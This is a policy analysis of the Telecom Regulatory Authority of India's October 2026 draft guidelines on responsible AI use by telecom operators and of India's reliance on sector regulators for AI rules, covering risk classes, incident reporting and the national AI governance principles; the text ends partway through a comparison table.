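# TRAI's October 2026 draft on AI in telecom and India's approach to AI rules

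## Who makes AI rules in India, and with what legal tools

India has no general law on artificial intelligence. Companies that use AI answer to older statutes on information technology and data protection and, in some industries, to an existing regulator. The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), the statutory regulator of telecom and broadcasting services, published draft Guidelines on Responsible Use of AI in Telecommunication Networks and Provision of Telecommunication Services on 30 October 2026. The draft would require every telecom operator to have a board-approved AI policy and to report its more serious AI failures to TRAI, according to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026).

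The draft's stated aim is "consistent and responsible implementation" in telecom of the India AI Governance Guidelines, the national principles and recommendations for all sectors, as the news agency IANS reported in Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that no new AI law for all sectors was needed "at this stage" and that sector regulators would remain responsible for oversight within their legal mandates, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), a release from the government's Press Information Bureau.

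The central government has written principles, and a regulator has now started turning them into duties for one industry. It is not yet clear whether sector regulators are becoming India's main route to AI rules. Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*, an article for the legal news site LiveLaw, calls the TRAI draft a roadmap for AI governance in India. That is a strong claim about a document that covers a single industry and is not yet final. TRAI first set a comment deadline of 27 November, then posted an extension letter, and its list of consultations still showed this one as open on 5 December. The extension probably means little, since 26 of the 30 most recent consultations on that list had one.

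### What operators use AI for

Much of the AI in Indian telecom is invisible to customers. It can predict a surge of mobile data traffic in one area so that the operator can add capacity, or detect a fault in network equipment before service fails (Kumar, 2026, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*). Operators also use AI to plan networks and save energy. At an industry event that TRAI hosted in January, speakers described networks that repair themselves and software that studies customers' behaviour to offer them tailored data packs (TRAI, 2026).

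Other uses of AI affect customers directly. Chatbots answer routine queries, and fraud systems look for suspicious calling patterns. Operators and the state both use AI to check identities. The Department of Telecommunications (DoT), which licenses the operators, runs a facial-recognition tool called ASTR that compares photographs in operators' customer records to find people who hold SIM cards under several names.

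TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said in January 2026 that India had more than 1.2 billion telecom subscribers and that operators' systems were detecting and blocking nearly 400 million spam calls or messages a day, Outlook Business reported. That is about one a day for every three subscribers. A summary of a summit session in Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* gives roughly the same figure for spam calls alone, but Lahoti's January wording, which covers messages too, seems the safer reading.

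Lahoti gave no error rate with the figure. At an error rate of one in a thousand, chosen here only for illustration, the filters would stop 400,000 legitimate calls or messages every day. According to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026), Lahoti warned in September 2026 of the harm from wrongly marking a legitimate customer or business as a threat, and said operators must plan for automated decisions that go wrong, including whether staff can quickly override them.

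### The ministries and the regulators

Six bodies matter most here, and only some of them can make a company do anything.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads national AI policy. It appointed the committee that drafted the national guidelines, and it is responsible for the Information Technology Act and the data protection law. It does not supervise banks or phone companies.

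In telecom, DoT decides who may run a network or sell a service, and on what terms. TRAI regulates how operators connect calls to one another's networks, what quality of service they deliver, and how they handle spam. TRAI can only advise on the terms of a licence or on revoking one, according to the statutory text in Indian Kanoon's *Section 11(1)(a) in The Telecom Regulatory Authority Of India Act, 1997*. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), which is part of DoT, writes technical standards for equipment and systems.

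In finance, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, both licenses and regulates banks, so it has much of the power that is divided between DoT and TRAI in telecom. When RBI tells a bank what it expects, the bank knows that RBI can also cancel its licence. RBI regulates other lenders as well. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates the securities markets, including exchanges, brokers and mutual funds, and also registers the firms it supervises.

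Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), in describing who handles AI risk, lists RBI, SEBI and the insurance regulator as bodies that enforce technology and cybersecurity norms in their fields. The list does not name TRAI, but it ends with "etc.", which presumably includes it.

### From recommendation to Act

Any of these bodies might want companies to test an AI system before using it, but the legal force of that request depends on the kind of document that contains it.

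A recommendation is the weakest tool, because it goes to the government and places no obligations on companies. TRAI's recommendations do not bind the central government, according to the text of the TRAI Act in LawX's *Section 11 of The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997*. DoT wrote to TRAI about AI in June 2019, and TRAI (2023) released its recommendations in July 2023, including one for an independent statutory authority to regulate uses of AI in India. India still has no such authority, although Lokmat Times reported that TRAI's chairman later said the government already had the recommendations and was working "quite seriously" on trustworthy AI.

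A technical standard describes how to build or measure something. TEC published one in 2023 for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard like this unless a body with more power requires it, for instance in a licence or a purchase contract.

The next legal tool is the guideline, which tells companies what a regulator expects of them. The TRAI draft is the telecom example, though an awkward one. It is titled only as guidance, but its contents read like obligations: companies must set up a committee, have an officer approve each system, and report incidents. The consequences of ignoring a guideline depend on whether some other legal power backs it.

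A direction is an order from TRAI. The Act lets TRAI order service providers to do whatever it thinks its work requires, but only on certain matters, as LawX's *Section 13 of The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997* shows. The contents list of India Code's *The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997* (1997) also includes a section on penalties for contravening TRAI's directions. TRAI had already issued a direction on AI in June 2023, more than three years before it drafted guidelines on using AI responsibly, when it ordered mobile operators to deploy spam detection based on AI and machine learning.

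A regulation is a standing rule for a whole class of companies, and it must go before Parliament. India's spam rules are a regulation, which TRAI made in 2018 and last amended in February 2025. TRAI proposed a further amendment in March 2026, partly because the large operators had by then begun using AI to detect spam, according to Indian Infrastructure's *TRAI releases draft Telecom Commercial Communication Preference (Third Amendment) Regulations, 2026* (2026). Callers whose numbers the AI flags could lose their connections even if no subscriber had complained, and the operator would cut off every connection tied to the violator, including those never used for spam, as the news agency PTI reported in PSU Watch's *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts* (2026). For an ordinary customer, this amendment could easily matter more than the entire AI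 draft, because it would set binding rules on what can happen to a person as a result of an AI system's output.

A licence condition is stronger still, because a company that breaks it risks losing its right to operate. The Telecommunications Act 2023 is replacing licences with "authorisations". DoT asked TRAI to consider the type, scope and terms of each one (TRAI, 2025), but DoT makes the final decision. DoT's 2025 draft rules create a category of company that may build and share digital infrastructure but may not sell bandwidth or telecom services (Mondaq, *India's telecom reform DoT releases draft authorisation for telecommunication network rules 2025*). DoT could set conditions on AI in the same way, for example by making an operator's authorisation depend on reporting AI failures.

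An Act of Parliament takes precedence over all of these. The Telecommunications Act 2023 gives DoT the power to authorise operators, and the TRAI Act 1997 gives TRAI all of its powers. The government would need Parliament to pass a law to create a new AI regulator with powers to punish, or to give TRAI powers it lacks.

The ranking is rough, and non-binding advice can later become binding. The infrastructure category in DoT's draft rules follows recommendations that TRAI made in April 2024, so those recommendations were on their way to becoming a condition of doing business for a whole class of companies. The 2023 AI recommendations have not made similar progress so far.

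TRAI regularly switches between these forms, which makes its choice of a guideline for AI more notable. Its list of releases shows that it issued two sets of recommendations and four sets of regulations between 26 October and 9 November 2026, on subjects from satellite networks to consumer complaints. The AI draft came out in the middle of that period. TRAI may have wanted something it could revise quickly as the technology changes, or it may have doubted that its power to make regulations covers AI as such. Only the second explanation would suggest a legal limit on how far India can regulate AI through its sector regulators.

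### One system, two regulators

A rule for one sector applies to companies in that business, while a rule for all sectors applies to any company that does or makes what the rule covers.

Suppose a software firm sells the same fraud-detection model to a bank and a mobile operator. The bank uses the model's score to decide whether to hold a payment, and the operator uses it to decide whether to block a phone number. Under sector rules, RBI oversees the bank's use and TRAI oversees the operator's. Each can ask for tests, records and a person able to step in, but they may ask for different tests or define "high risk" differently. This can happen even within a single corporate group. Bharti Airtel, one of the largest mobile operators, has a payments bank that RBI regulates.

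The software firm answers to neither regulator. This is a large gap because operators buy so much of their technology. Reliance Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea and the state-owned BSNL all work with many equipment makers, cloud providers and AI companies (Baburajan, *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*, 2026). TRAI would address the gap by making operators directly answerable for whatever goes wrong with the AI they use, including AI they buy from vendors (Hindustan Times, *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator*, 2026). An operator would then have to obtain by contract what TRAI cannot demand from the vendor, such as test results or a warning before the model changes. A company of Jio's size can probably insist on that, but a small internet provider buying from a global cloud company may have to accept the standard terms.

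A general AI rule could instead apply to the software firm itself, or to fraud scoring wherever it takes place. The firm would test its model once, against one set of requirements, and the bank and the operator could both rely on the result. India already has a general law of this type for personal data, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023. It covers both companies, and a single body, the Data Protection Board, enforces it. But the Act does not limit how often a fraud model may wrongly flag honest customers.

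There is a good argument for leaving that limit to the sector regulators, because mistakes do different damage in each sector. A wrongly held payment arrives late, while a wrongly blocked number can cut a person off from work, family and the one-time codes that Indian banks send by text message. TRAI is better placed than a general AI authority to know how long an operator takes to restore a line. A single rule for both cases would have to be very long or rather vague. The argument is weaker if the software firm also sells the same model to a recruitment agency to screen job applicants for signs of dishonesty, because no sector regulator exists to write that rule.

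## What TRAI's draft would require of telecom operators

The draft would place every duty on telecom operators, and several would apply before an operator puts an AI system into use. A software firm that sells the same fraud-detection model to a bank and a mobile operator would have no duties under the draft. The details below come from the official statement and from press reports that quote the draft.

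### The failures TRAI has in mind

TRAI says bias, "model drift" and adversarial attacks could weaken telecom infrastructure, especially its critical components, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026).

Bias means errors that consistently run in the same direction. If an operator trains a demand forecast mostly on city records, the forecast may always be too low for villages, which then get too little capacity. Drift is a change in how a model behaves, often a slow loss of accuracy as conditions move away from its training data. For example, a filter that catches most fraudsters in January may miss many by June because they have changed their methods. In an adversarial attack, someone feeds a system inputs designed to fool it. A spammer might space out calls to look like a small clinic phoning its patients.

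TRAI links these risks to poor checks before deployment and poor supervision afterwards, both of systems that keep learning and of what it calls "systemic interactions". For example, one program might shut down lightly used radio cells to save power while another moves customers between cells to relieve congestion. If the traffic program empties a cell for a few minutes, the power program could turn it off as idle, and the customers could not be moved back. Both programs would have worked as designed, so testing either one alone would have found no fault.

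These reasons are mostly about the network. The official statement, as Prokerala carried it, also stressed telecom's role in emergency response and national security. That focus is sensible for a telecom regulator, but it is less suited to a common harm, the wrongly blocked phone number, which doesn't affect how the network runs. The draft addresses such harm mainly through the risk classes and a separate record of harm to users.

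### Before a system goes live

The draft covers companies licensed under the old Telegraph Act as well as those licensed or authorised under the Telecommunications Act 2023, so an operator could not avoid its requirements by delaying the move to the new Act. According to EconoTimes, it applies only to companies that use AI in their networks or services, or plan to. It also covers companies that only build or maintain networks and don't deal with ordinary customers.

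The draft does not cover equipment makers such as Nokia and Ericsson, even though they now build AI into the networks they sell. It also seems not to cover DoT, which runs the ASTR facial-recognition tool itself and is not an operator. It probably does not cover an operator's software for screening job applicants either, because that software is not part of a network or a telecom service.

Each operator would have to write its own AI policy and get its board or other governing body to approve it. The policy would have to cover risk classes, deployment approvals, incidents, human oversight, data and customer complaints, and the operator would have to review it at least once every financial year. The policy matters because TRAI sets the topics but leaves much of the content to the operator. RBI is also working on AI guidance for lenders, so a group like Airtel, which has a payments bank, may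 end up writing two such policies.

Baburajan expects board approval to make AI a concern for the whole company, when it might otherwise be left to network engineers or the IT department. That is plausible at Jio or Airtel. At a local internet provider, the same two or three people may serve as the board, the senior executive and the network engineer, in which case board approval would add little more than a signature.

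The operator must also classify its AI systems as high, medium or low risk. It must consider how important each system is to the network and its services, and how the system could affect consumers and the operator's financial and operational results.

A product's risk class can depend on how an operator combines these factors. If a spam filter makes mistakes, the network keeps running and the operator loses little money, but a customer whose number it blocks may miss a job offer. An operator that averages the factors could call the filter medium or even low risk, while one that goes by the worst factor would call it high. TRAI does not appear to have set any weights, so two companies could put the same product in different classes and both comply with the rules.

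It is also unclear how much a high-risk rating changes what an operator must do. As EconoTimes describes the draft, a designated officer must approve every AI system before use, and pre-deployment assessments are not limited to high-risk systems. The rating may matter mainly under the operator's own policy, which could, for instance, use it to set how long tests run or how senior the approving officer must be. If so, a company could label a system high-risk and then treat it much like the rest.

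The designated officer presumably works for the operator, and nothing reported from the draft requires TRAI's approval before a system launches. This keeps the process quick, and if the system fails, there is a named person who decided it was ready. But the officer may report to the managers who want to launch it.

TRAI also wants validation, conformity and impact assessments before an operator deploys or modifies a system. In ordinary usage, validation checks whether a system does its job under realistic conditions. A conformity assessment compares it with a standard or a list of requirements, and an impact assessment estimates who would be hurt, and how badly, if the system is wrong. Kumar describes the checks more simply, as testing whether the system works correctly, gives fair results and functions reliably.

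The value of a conformity assessment depends on the standard it uses. TEC's 2023 fairness standard is an obvious candidate for part of the assessment, and a requirement of this kind could give operators a practical reason to follow that standard, which is voluntary. The standard would not help much with assessing reliability, which matters more than fairness for software that runs a network.

Operators' workload could depend heavily on what counts as a "modification". Many AI systems change often, as vendors ship updates and some models retrain on new data every night. If retraining counts, an operator would need to reassess those models every morning, which nobody could do properly. If only a redesign counts, a model could change a great deal through small updates without being reassessed, which is close to the drift TRAI says it is worried about. A workable rule would probably require a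 new assessment when a system's measured performance changes by more than a set amount.

Every system must have "appropriate human oversight" under a mechanism the operator defines beforehand. Kumar reports that employees would have to monitor the systems and step in when they make wrong decisions. Some uses involve too many decisions for people to check each one. Operators' systems block nearly 400 million calls and messages each day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would get through 2,880 in eight hours, so the industry would need about 140,000 reviewers to check them all.

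Oversight at that scale has to take other forms, such as checking samples, setting the threshold at which the filter blocks a call, and reversing mistakes quickly. TRAI's chairman, Lahoti, described roughly this approach in September. The Pioneer reported that he asked companies to keep logs of automated decisions and to consider whether a service can continue when the AI it depends on is unavailable. Operators could easily neglect continuity, but it matters because an engineer can overrule a traffic system only if there is another way to run the network.

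The draft calls for operators to handle data securely and lawfully. They already have to obey the data protection law, but this requirement would bring the question of lawfulness before the officer who approves the system. Telecom data is unusually revealing because the records that help an operator forecast congestion also show where people sleep and work.

The draft would also require each operator to set up an AI Governance and Safety Committee, with its board's approval and under a senior executive. The committee would review how AI systems perform at least once every financial year, look for risks and make sure they are corrected. Because these systems can get noticeably worse within weeks, operators would have to rely mainly on the staff who monitor them daily to catch drift. The yearly review seems better suited to questions such as whether the operator should keep using a system.

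### When something goes wrong

After deployment, the operator must record and investigate every AI incident and grade its severity as critical, high, moderate or low. It must report critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI in a "prescribed format, manner and timeframe". Operators may also have to report the same incident to other agencies.

The scope of the duty to investigate every incident depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If a single wrongly blocked call counts, operators could have far more incidents than they could investigate one by one, and they would have to group such errors and investigate the pattern. That would be reasonable, but it would let operators decide when scattered mistakes have become a pattern, and a company may be slow to notice a pattern that it would then have to report.

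TRAI also wants two central databases, one for AI incidents and one for reports of AI-related harm to telecom users and how the operator resolved them. According to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*, operators would need to keep these databases themselves, and the records can support investigations and the resolution of complaints.

On that reading, TRAI would routinely receive reports only of incidents in the two upper grades, and no one would routinely see all the operators' moderate incidents together. If four operators bought the same vendor's fraud model and each had a moderate problem with it in the same month, each would record and investigate the problem but not report it. A regulator looking at all four records would see a defective product in use across most of the country's mobile lines. TRAI could fix this fairly easily by asking for a quarterly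 summary of lower-grade incidents that names the vendor.

The database of harm has a different weakness, which is that customers usually do not know whether AI was involved when a call fails or an operator rejects their application for a SIM card. They will complain that the phone does not work, and unless the operator's staff trace the complaint to an AI system, it will go into the ordinary complaints records. If the harm database stays nearly empty as a result, TRAI would need some way to tell whether the AI is working well or nobody is checking for harm.

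Operators would be responsible for meeting these requirements even if a supplier built all or part of the system. An operator will often adjust a vendor's general model on its own traffic records, and after a failure each side can blame the other's contribution. TRAI could hold the operator responsible without first deciding which side caused the failure.

But a company has to know it has an AI system before it can be accountable for it. AI increasingly comes inside other products. Nokia, for example, has introduced a platform with the chipmaker NVIDIA on which operators can build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to run their networks. An operator could also receive AI in a routine software update to equipment it bought years ago. Baburajan suggests that the proposals could encourage operators to keep inventories of their AI applications. An inventory seems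 almost unavoidable, since an officer cannot approve a system the company does not know it is running.

### A traffic system, from purchase to failure

Suppose a mobile operator wants to buy an AI system to manage network traffic. The system forecasts demand in each area, moves capacity to where it predicts a crowd, and puts quiet cells into sleep mode at night to save electricity. The operator already has a board-approved policy, so its staff start by assigning the system a risk class. Kumar gives traffic management as an example of a system operators could class as high-risk, because a wrong decision could disrupt mobile service in an area.

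Next, the operator will need a contract that gives it test results, notice of updates, and access to logs that show why the system did what it did. Without those logs, it will be unable to investigate a failure.

To validate the system, engineers could run it for some weeks without giving it control and compare its forecasts with what actually happened. They would want those weeks to include a festival or a big cricket match, because ordinary days are easy to predict. The impact assessment would identify the places where a mistake could do the most harm, such as a district hospital or a stretch of coast where people depend on phones for cyclone warnings. The engineers might then bar the system from putting the cells that serve those places to sleep. They would also write down who in the control room can overrule the system, and how the network returns to fixed settings when they do. The designated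 officer reads all this and approves the system.

For seven months the system works well. Then the vendor sends an update that makes it save more energy. This is a modification, so the operator should repeat the assessments, but the vendor describes it as minor and the operator's staff check it only against recent data. Meanwhile, a new bus terminal has opened on the edge of a mid-sized town, and people now arrive there late at night, a pattern missing from the model's training data. One night before a holiday, the system puts several cells near the terminal to sleep, the remaining cells overload, and 40,000 people lose service for three hours before an engineer overrides the system.

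The operator had both safeguards that should have caught this. New assessments might have shown that the update left less spare capacity at night, and closer monitoring might have shown that the forecasts around the terminal were getting worse. TRAI's draft would require the operator to have these procedures, but it cannot ensure that staff carry them out well, and a committee that meets once a year would not have helped.

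The operator records the incident and begins to investigate. It also has to grade the incident, but the draft gives little guidance on how to do so. Business Standard (2026) reported that Vodafone Idea, the smallest of the three big private operators, had about 200 million users in October. For a company of that size, 40,000 people is 0.02% of its customers. By that measure the failure looks low or moderate, and the operator would not report it to TRAI. But nobody near the terminal could call an ambulance, and judged by that effect on the town, the failure looks high or critical. Grading by share of customers would also favour the largest companies, since the same failure would affect a smaller fraction of their customers.

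The operator would send TRAI a report only if it grades the incident as high. Otherwise, the report would stay in the operator's own database, along with any complaints its staff can link to the traffic system. The operator could try to recover money from the vendor under the contract, but TRAI would still hold the operator responsible.

The people who lost service would probably get no compensation. Separate quality-of-service rules that TRAI issued on 1 December require operators to offer rebates or longer plan validity for network outages of more than 24 hours, and this one lasted three hours. The same rules require operators to add capacity when use of their 5G networks exceeds set limits, which gives them another reason to want software that spreads traffic efficiently. Systems like this one will therefore probably become more common whatever happens to the AI draft.

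### The same steps for a chatbot

A chatbot that answers routine questions about bills and data packs would go through much of the same process, with less at stake. Kumar suggests it may fall into a lower risk class. An officer would still have to approve it, and staff would still have to check that it works and gives fair results. In India, that includes testing it in languages besides English and Hindi.

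A chatbot's errors are usually small. For example, it tells a customer that a plan includes roaming in Dubai, and the customer travels there and gets a large bill. The operator records a low-severity incident, refunds the customer and does not report it to TRAI. That seems about right, because a regulator that required a report for every chatbot error would soon have too many to read.

But if the chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 200,000 people in a month, the total harm may exceed that of a three-hour outage in one town, even though no single conversation would count as serious. Whether the operator has to report the error depends on whether it grades the wrong answers separately or together.

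A system's risk class can also go out of date. Many companies begin with a chatbot that only answers questions and later let it act, for example by changing a customer's plan or replacing a lost SIM card. A fraudster who talks such a chatbot into moving a phone number to a new SIM can receive the victim's bank codes, so the operator would be running a high-risk system still classed as low-risk. The rule on modifications ought to cover this, provided the operator treats a new permission as a modification even when the model hasn't changed.

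### What TRAI has left blank

TRAI has not yet defined the criteria for the four severity grades or set reporting deadlines, according to Free Press Journal. The draft refers to a "prescribed" format and timeframe, which suggests that TRAI plans to set both later. Waiting has some merit, since TRAI has little experience of AI incidents and a badly chosen threshold might be hard to change once companies have built their systems around it.

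As a result, operators are commenting on a reporting duty without knowing how much work it would involve. A six-hour deadline would require people on call every night who understand the AI well enough to write a first report, while existing compliance staff could handle a thirty-day deadline. The severity criteria matter even more, because they determine whether TRAI receives a few reports a year or several a day. Without them, each operator would presumably write its own under the heading of incident management, and would have an obvious reason to make them lenient, since they would apply to its own failures.

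The draft also has no estimate of compliance costs, as EconoTimes points out. Baburajan expects that operators may have to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cybersecurity and training. Much of the cost looks fixed, because a company needs a policy, a committee, a designated officer and two databases whether it has 4,000 customers or 400 million. EconoTimes mentions no exemption for small companies. If the final version has none, a small provider might reasonably decide to avoid AI or, worse for everyone, to avoid finding out whether its equipment contains any.

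TRAI has also not given a date for the final version. The draft asked for comments by 27 November, but TRAI can extend its deadlines at the last moment. In April, it announced an extension for a set of draft consumer-protection rules on the day comments were due, after requests from companies and their association, according to TRAI's *Extension of last date to receive comments on the Draft Telecom Consumers* (2026). None of these duties applies until TRAI finishes the AI guidelines, and even then their legal force will be open to argument.

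## The government's case for relying on existing regulators

TRAI presents its draft as a way to carry out the national guidelines in telecom, so much of the case for the draft depends on the case for those guidelines. The guidelines, written by a committee, recommend that the government leave AI mostly to India's existing laws and regulators and add rules where it finds gaps.

### Two release dates

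The work began in 2023, when the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser. A subcommittee wrote a first draft, which MeitY published in January 2025. The draft received more than 2,500 responses, and in July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review them and write the final version.

Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired that committee. The members listed in the Press Information Bureau text of the guidelines include MeitY officials, a law firm partner, people from the government think tank NITI Aayog and one DoT official. None of them came from TRAI, RBI or SEBI, which is odd because the plan depends heavily on those regulators. The committee did, however, adapt its seven principles from a report that an RBI committee had published in August 2025.

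MeitY issued the guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025). TRAI's official statement, as carried by Prokerala, dates them to February 2026, probably because the government launched them a second time. A Press Information Bureau explainer published on 15 February 2026 describes the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", the international meeting India hosted that month. The November date is correct for the text itself, which refers to the summit as a future event, and a minister was discussing the guidelines in Parliament by December 2025. TRAI therefore took almost a year to turn them into a draft for telecom.

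### What the committee recommended

The committee calls its principles "sutras", after the Sanskrit word for short, memorable rules. It considers trust the foundation because, in its view, people will not adopt AI without it. "People first" means that humans should, as far as possible, have final control over AI systems. Fairness and equity require testing systems so that they do not discriminate, particularly against marginalised communities. Accountability means assigning responsibility according to what each company does, how much harm it could cause and what precautions it has to take. A system that is "understandable by design" comes with explanations and disclosures that users and regulators can follow, as far as the technology allows. Safety, resilience and sustainability cover early warnings of failure and economical use of resources.

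Under the remaining sutra, "innovation over restraint", the committee would put responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal. It is the only sutra that gives regulators a default for close cases, but other things are rarely equal. For example, an operator deciding whether to launch a fraud filter now or test it for two more months has to weigh the fraud it would miss by waiting against the honest callers it would block by launching now, and the sutra does not help much with that decision.

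The recommendations fall into six areas. Two of them, infrastructure and capacity building, aim to promote AI through subsidised computing, shared data and training. The government's data-sharing platform, AIKosh, grew from 1,500 datasets at the end of August 2025 to more than 9,500 by mid-February 2026, according to the two government documents.

On policy and regulation, the committee wants existing laws reviewed, and amended where they fall short. On risk mitigation, it proposes an Indian method of assessing AI risks, a national database of AI incidents, and voluntary commitments by companies. It also favours what it calls "techno-legal" measures, which build a legal requirement into the design of a system. One Indian example is a data-sharing system that releases personal data only with a digital token recording the person's consent. On accountability, the committee prefers graded liability,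 so that a developer and a company using its model would each answer for their own part. The last area, institutions, covers the bodies that would coordinate these measures.

The action plan sorts the work into short, medium and long term but gives no dates. The government would first set up the coordinating bodies, develop the risk framework, look for legal gaps and publish a circular listing the laws that apply to AI. Common standards, the incident database and legal amendments would come next. The long-term list includes new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities", so the committee did not rule them out.

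The committee wanted a national scheme for classifying AI risks to be set up early, with input from each sector. TRAI's draft would have every operator sort its own systems into three classes, and the reported parts of the draft don't mention a national scheme. If MeitY produces one later, operators may have to classify their systems again.

The practical guidance for companies is fairly mild. They should obey the law and be able to show that they do, adopt voluntary standards, and give people a way to report harm. They should also publish reports on the risks their systems pose to people in India, or send the reports confidentially to a regulator if they contain sensitive information.

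The committee says regulators should focus on real and present harm and on threats to life, livelihood or well-being, using the least burdensome tool that works. They should avoid "compliance-heavy requirements", such as mandatory approvals and licensing conditions, unless they consider these necessary.

TRAI's draft is hard to reconcile with that last piece of advice, since even a chatbot that answers questions about bills would need an officer's approval. TRAI could reply that the committee meant approvals by a regulator, and that nearly everything in the draft happens inside the company. It could also cite the committee's recommendation to require human oversight in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure, which the committee says includes telecom networks. TRAI and operators can therefore both cite the guidelines, TRAI for a heavy approach and operators for a light one.

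### Why the committee did not want an AI law

The committee says that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage, given the current assessment of risks. It says India's general approach is to "govern the applications of AI by empowering the relevant sectoral regulators" and to leave the underlying technology alone. Those regulators would take the lead in monitoring harm, giving guidance and enforcing rules in their own fields.

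The best argument for relying on existing regulators is that much of what people fear from AI is already illegal. Someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. A company that exaggerates what its AI product can do may break the Consumer Protection Act. The committee lists laws on disability, transgender rights, wages and caste as applying to hiring tools that discriminate. A new AI law would repeat many of these provisions, and courts would have to work out which statute governs a case.

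Where an old law falls short, the government can amend it. The committee's clearest example is the law against prenatal sex selection. Someone could find out the sex of a foetus by misusing an AI model that analyses medical images, so the committee wants the government to review that law. A short amendment to a law that doctors and inspectors already know would probably do more good in this case than a clause in a general AI Act.

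The committee acknowledges larger gaps. The Information Technology Act protects "intermediaries", including telecom operators, from liability for content that other people send, as long as the intermediary does not select or modify it. This gives an operator some protection for customers' messages, but probably none for its own chatbot's answers, because the chatbot composes them. The committee wants Parliament to clarify how the Act applies to AI systems. The committee also cites the data protection law as a safeguard against misuse of personal data in training, but that law was not in force when the committee wrote, because the government had not yet issued the rules.

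Amending existing laws is a good alternative to passing a new one only if the amendments are made, and progress on copyright has been discouraging. The drafting committee left the training of AI on copyrighted work to another government committee, which finished a first paper in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the second paper had still not appeared by October 2026. Other amendments may go faster, since copyright is an unusually bitter dispute between publishers and technology companies, though liability for AI mistakes is also a difficult subject.

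Another argument is that existing regulators know their industries. The committee says people should be able to review and override AI decisions at critical points, but that this does not work in high-speed algorithmic trading, where it suggests circuit breakers and automatic checks. A general law requiring a person to review every important decision would therefore be impractical for such trading. SEBI, the securities regulator, already knows this, and knows how long trading can be halted before the halt does damage.

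TRAI's chairman, Lahoti, showed the same kind of knowledge in September, when he warned that more intelligent networks must not create new "single points of failure", according to The Pioneer. Network engineers worry about this risk, but a general AI authority might spend its first year on chatbot bias before considering what happens to emergency calls when network traffic software stops.

The committee concedes, however, that officials and regulators often lack the technical grounding to evaluate AI purchases, manage the risks or oversee how organisations use the systems. It also mentions limits on regulators' capacity. An experienced telecom regulator can recognise a bad outage but may be unable to tell whether an operator has tested a fraud model properly. The committee proposes training and a central institute to supply the expertise.

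The case for principles over detailed rules is that AI changes faster than Parliament can legislate. The principle "People first" applies to an AI agent that reconfigures a network just as it applies to a chatbot, while a statute written for chatbots might not cover the agent. The committee itself says agents that act autonomously or work together may force a rethink of current approaches.

Union minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said on 8 October that MeitY would release a consultation paper within a month. By 6 December MeitY had not released it and cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). If two months of progress can delay a consultation paper, a detailed statute would have become outdated quickly. But the delay also shows the drawback of waiting for the technology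 to settle, since it may never do so.

Principles last partly because they leave details open. An operator that reads "fairness and equity" still doesn't know how large a difference in error rates between Tamil and Hindi speakers is acceptable. Someone has to set that limit, and it will go out of date. The sensible version of the government's plan is to keep the principles fixed and let regulators set such limits in documents they can revise within months. TRAI's draft is the right kind of document for this, but it doesn't set these limits.

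### The bodies meant to coordinate the regulators

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to keep AI rules compatible when each regulator writes its own. The group would be a small permanent body chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, with seats for five ministries and departments, including MeitY and DoT, and for regulators including TRAI, RBI and SEBI. TRAI and RBI could use the group to agree on one set of tests for a fraud model that a vendor sells to both banks and operators. The committee did not propose a statute to back the group, so the group would presumably have to persuade regulators rather than overrule them.

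Two other bodies would support the group. MeitY would appoint a Technology and Policy Expert Committee of specialists in fields such as machine learning, law and national security to brief the group on new capabilities and gaps in regulation. The AI Safety Institute would test AI systems, draft standards and evaluation methods, and advise regulators and companies. It would work as the hub of a network of partner institutions.

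Of the three, only the institute clearly exists. MeitY's secretary wrote in the foreword to the guidelines that the government had already set it up under the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. The institute's activities in late 2026 are much less clear. TRAI's draft calls for validation and conformity assessments, the sort of work the institute's methods should support, but none of the reports on the draft mentions the institute.

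The February explainer still listed the governance group as a recommendation. Two months later, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) described a newly formed Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group. The similar name and the timing suggest that this is a version of the group the committee proposed, though the two could be separate. There is no comparable sign of the expert committee.

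According to Aryan, the new group planned to argue for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of large language models and chatbots. If this is the body the committee had in mind, the group meant to coordinate existing regulators was leaning towards such a framework less than six months after the guidelines came out. The two approaches are compatible, because a law could cover developers, whom no sector regulator supervises as such, and leave banks and telecom operators to RBI and TRAI. But this would be a different plan from the one the committee published, and a more convincing way to regulate a fraud model supplied by a vendor.

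Without a working group, TRAI has had to decide for itself what the principles mean in telecom. This is tolerable when one regulator does it, but once RBI and SEBI finish their guidance, differences in definitions and risk classes will be harder to remove because companies will have built their procedures around them.

### How the draft matches the seven principles

TRAI claims to be implementing the guidelines, using wording from their preface. Judging by the duties that EconoTimes, Kumar and Free Press Journal describe, the claim is reasonably accurate for four of the seven principles.

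| Principle | Closest duty in the TRAI draft | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is the foundation | No specific duty, though all of them could help | Anything an operator could check |
| People first | Human oversight, with staff able to step in | Training for those staff |
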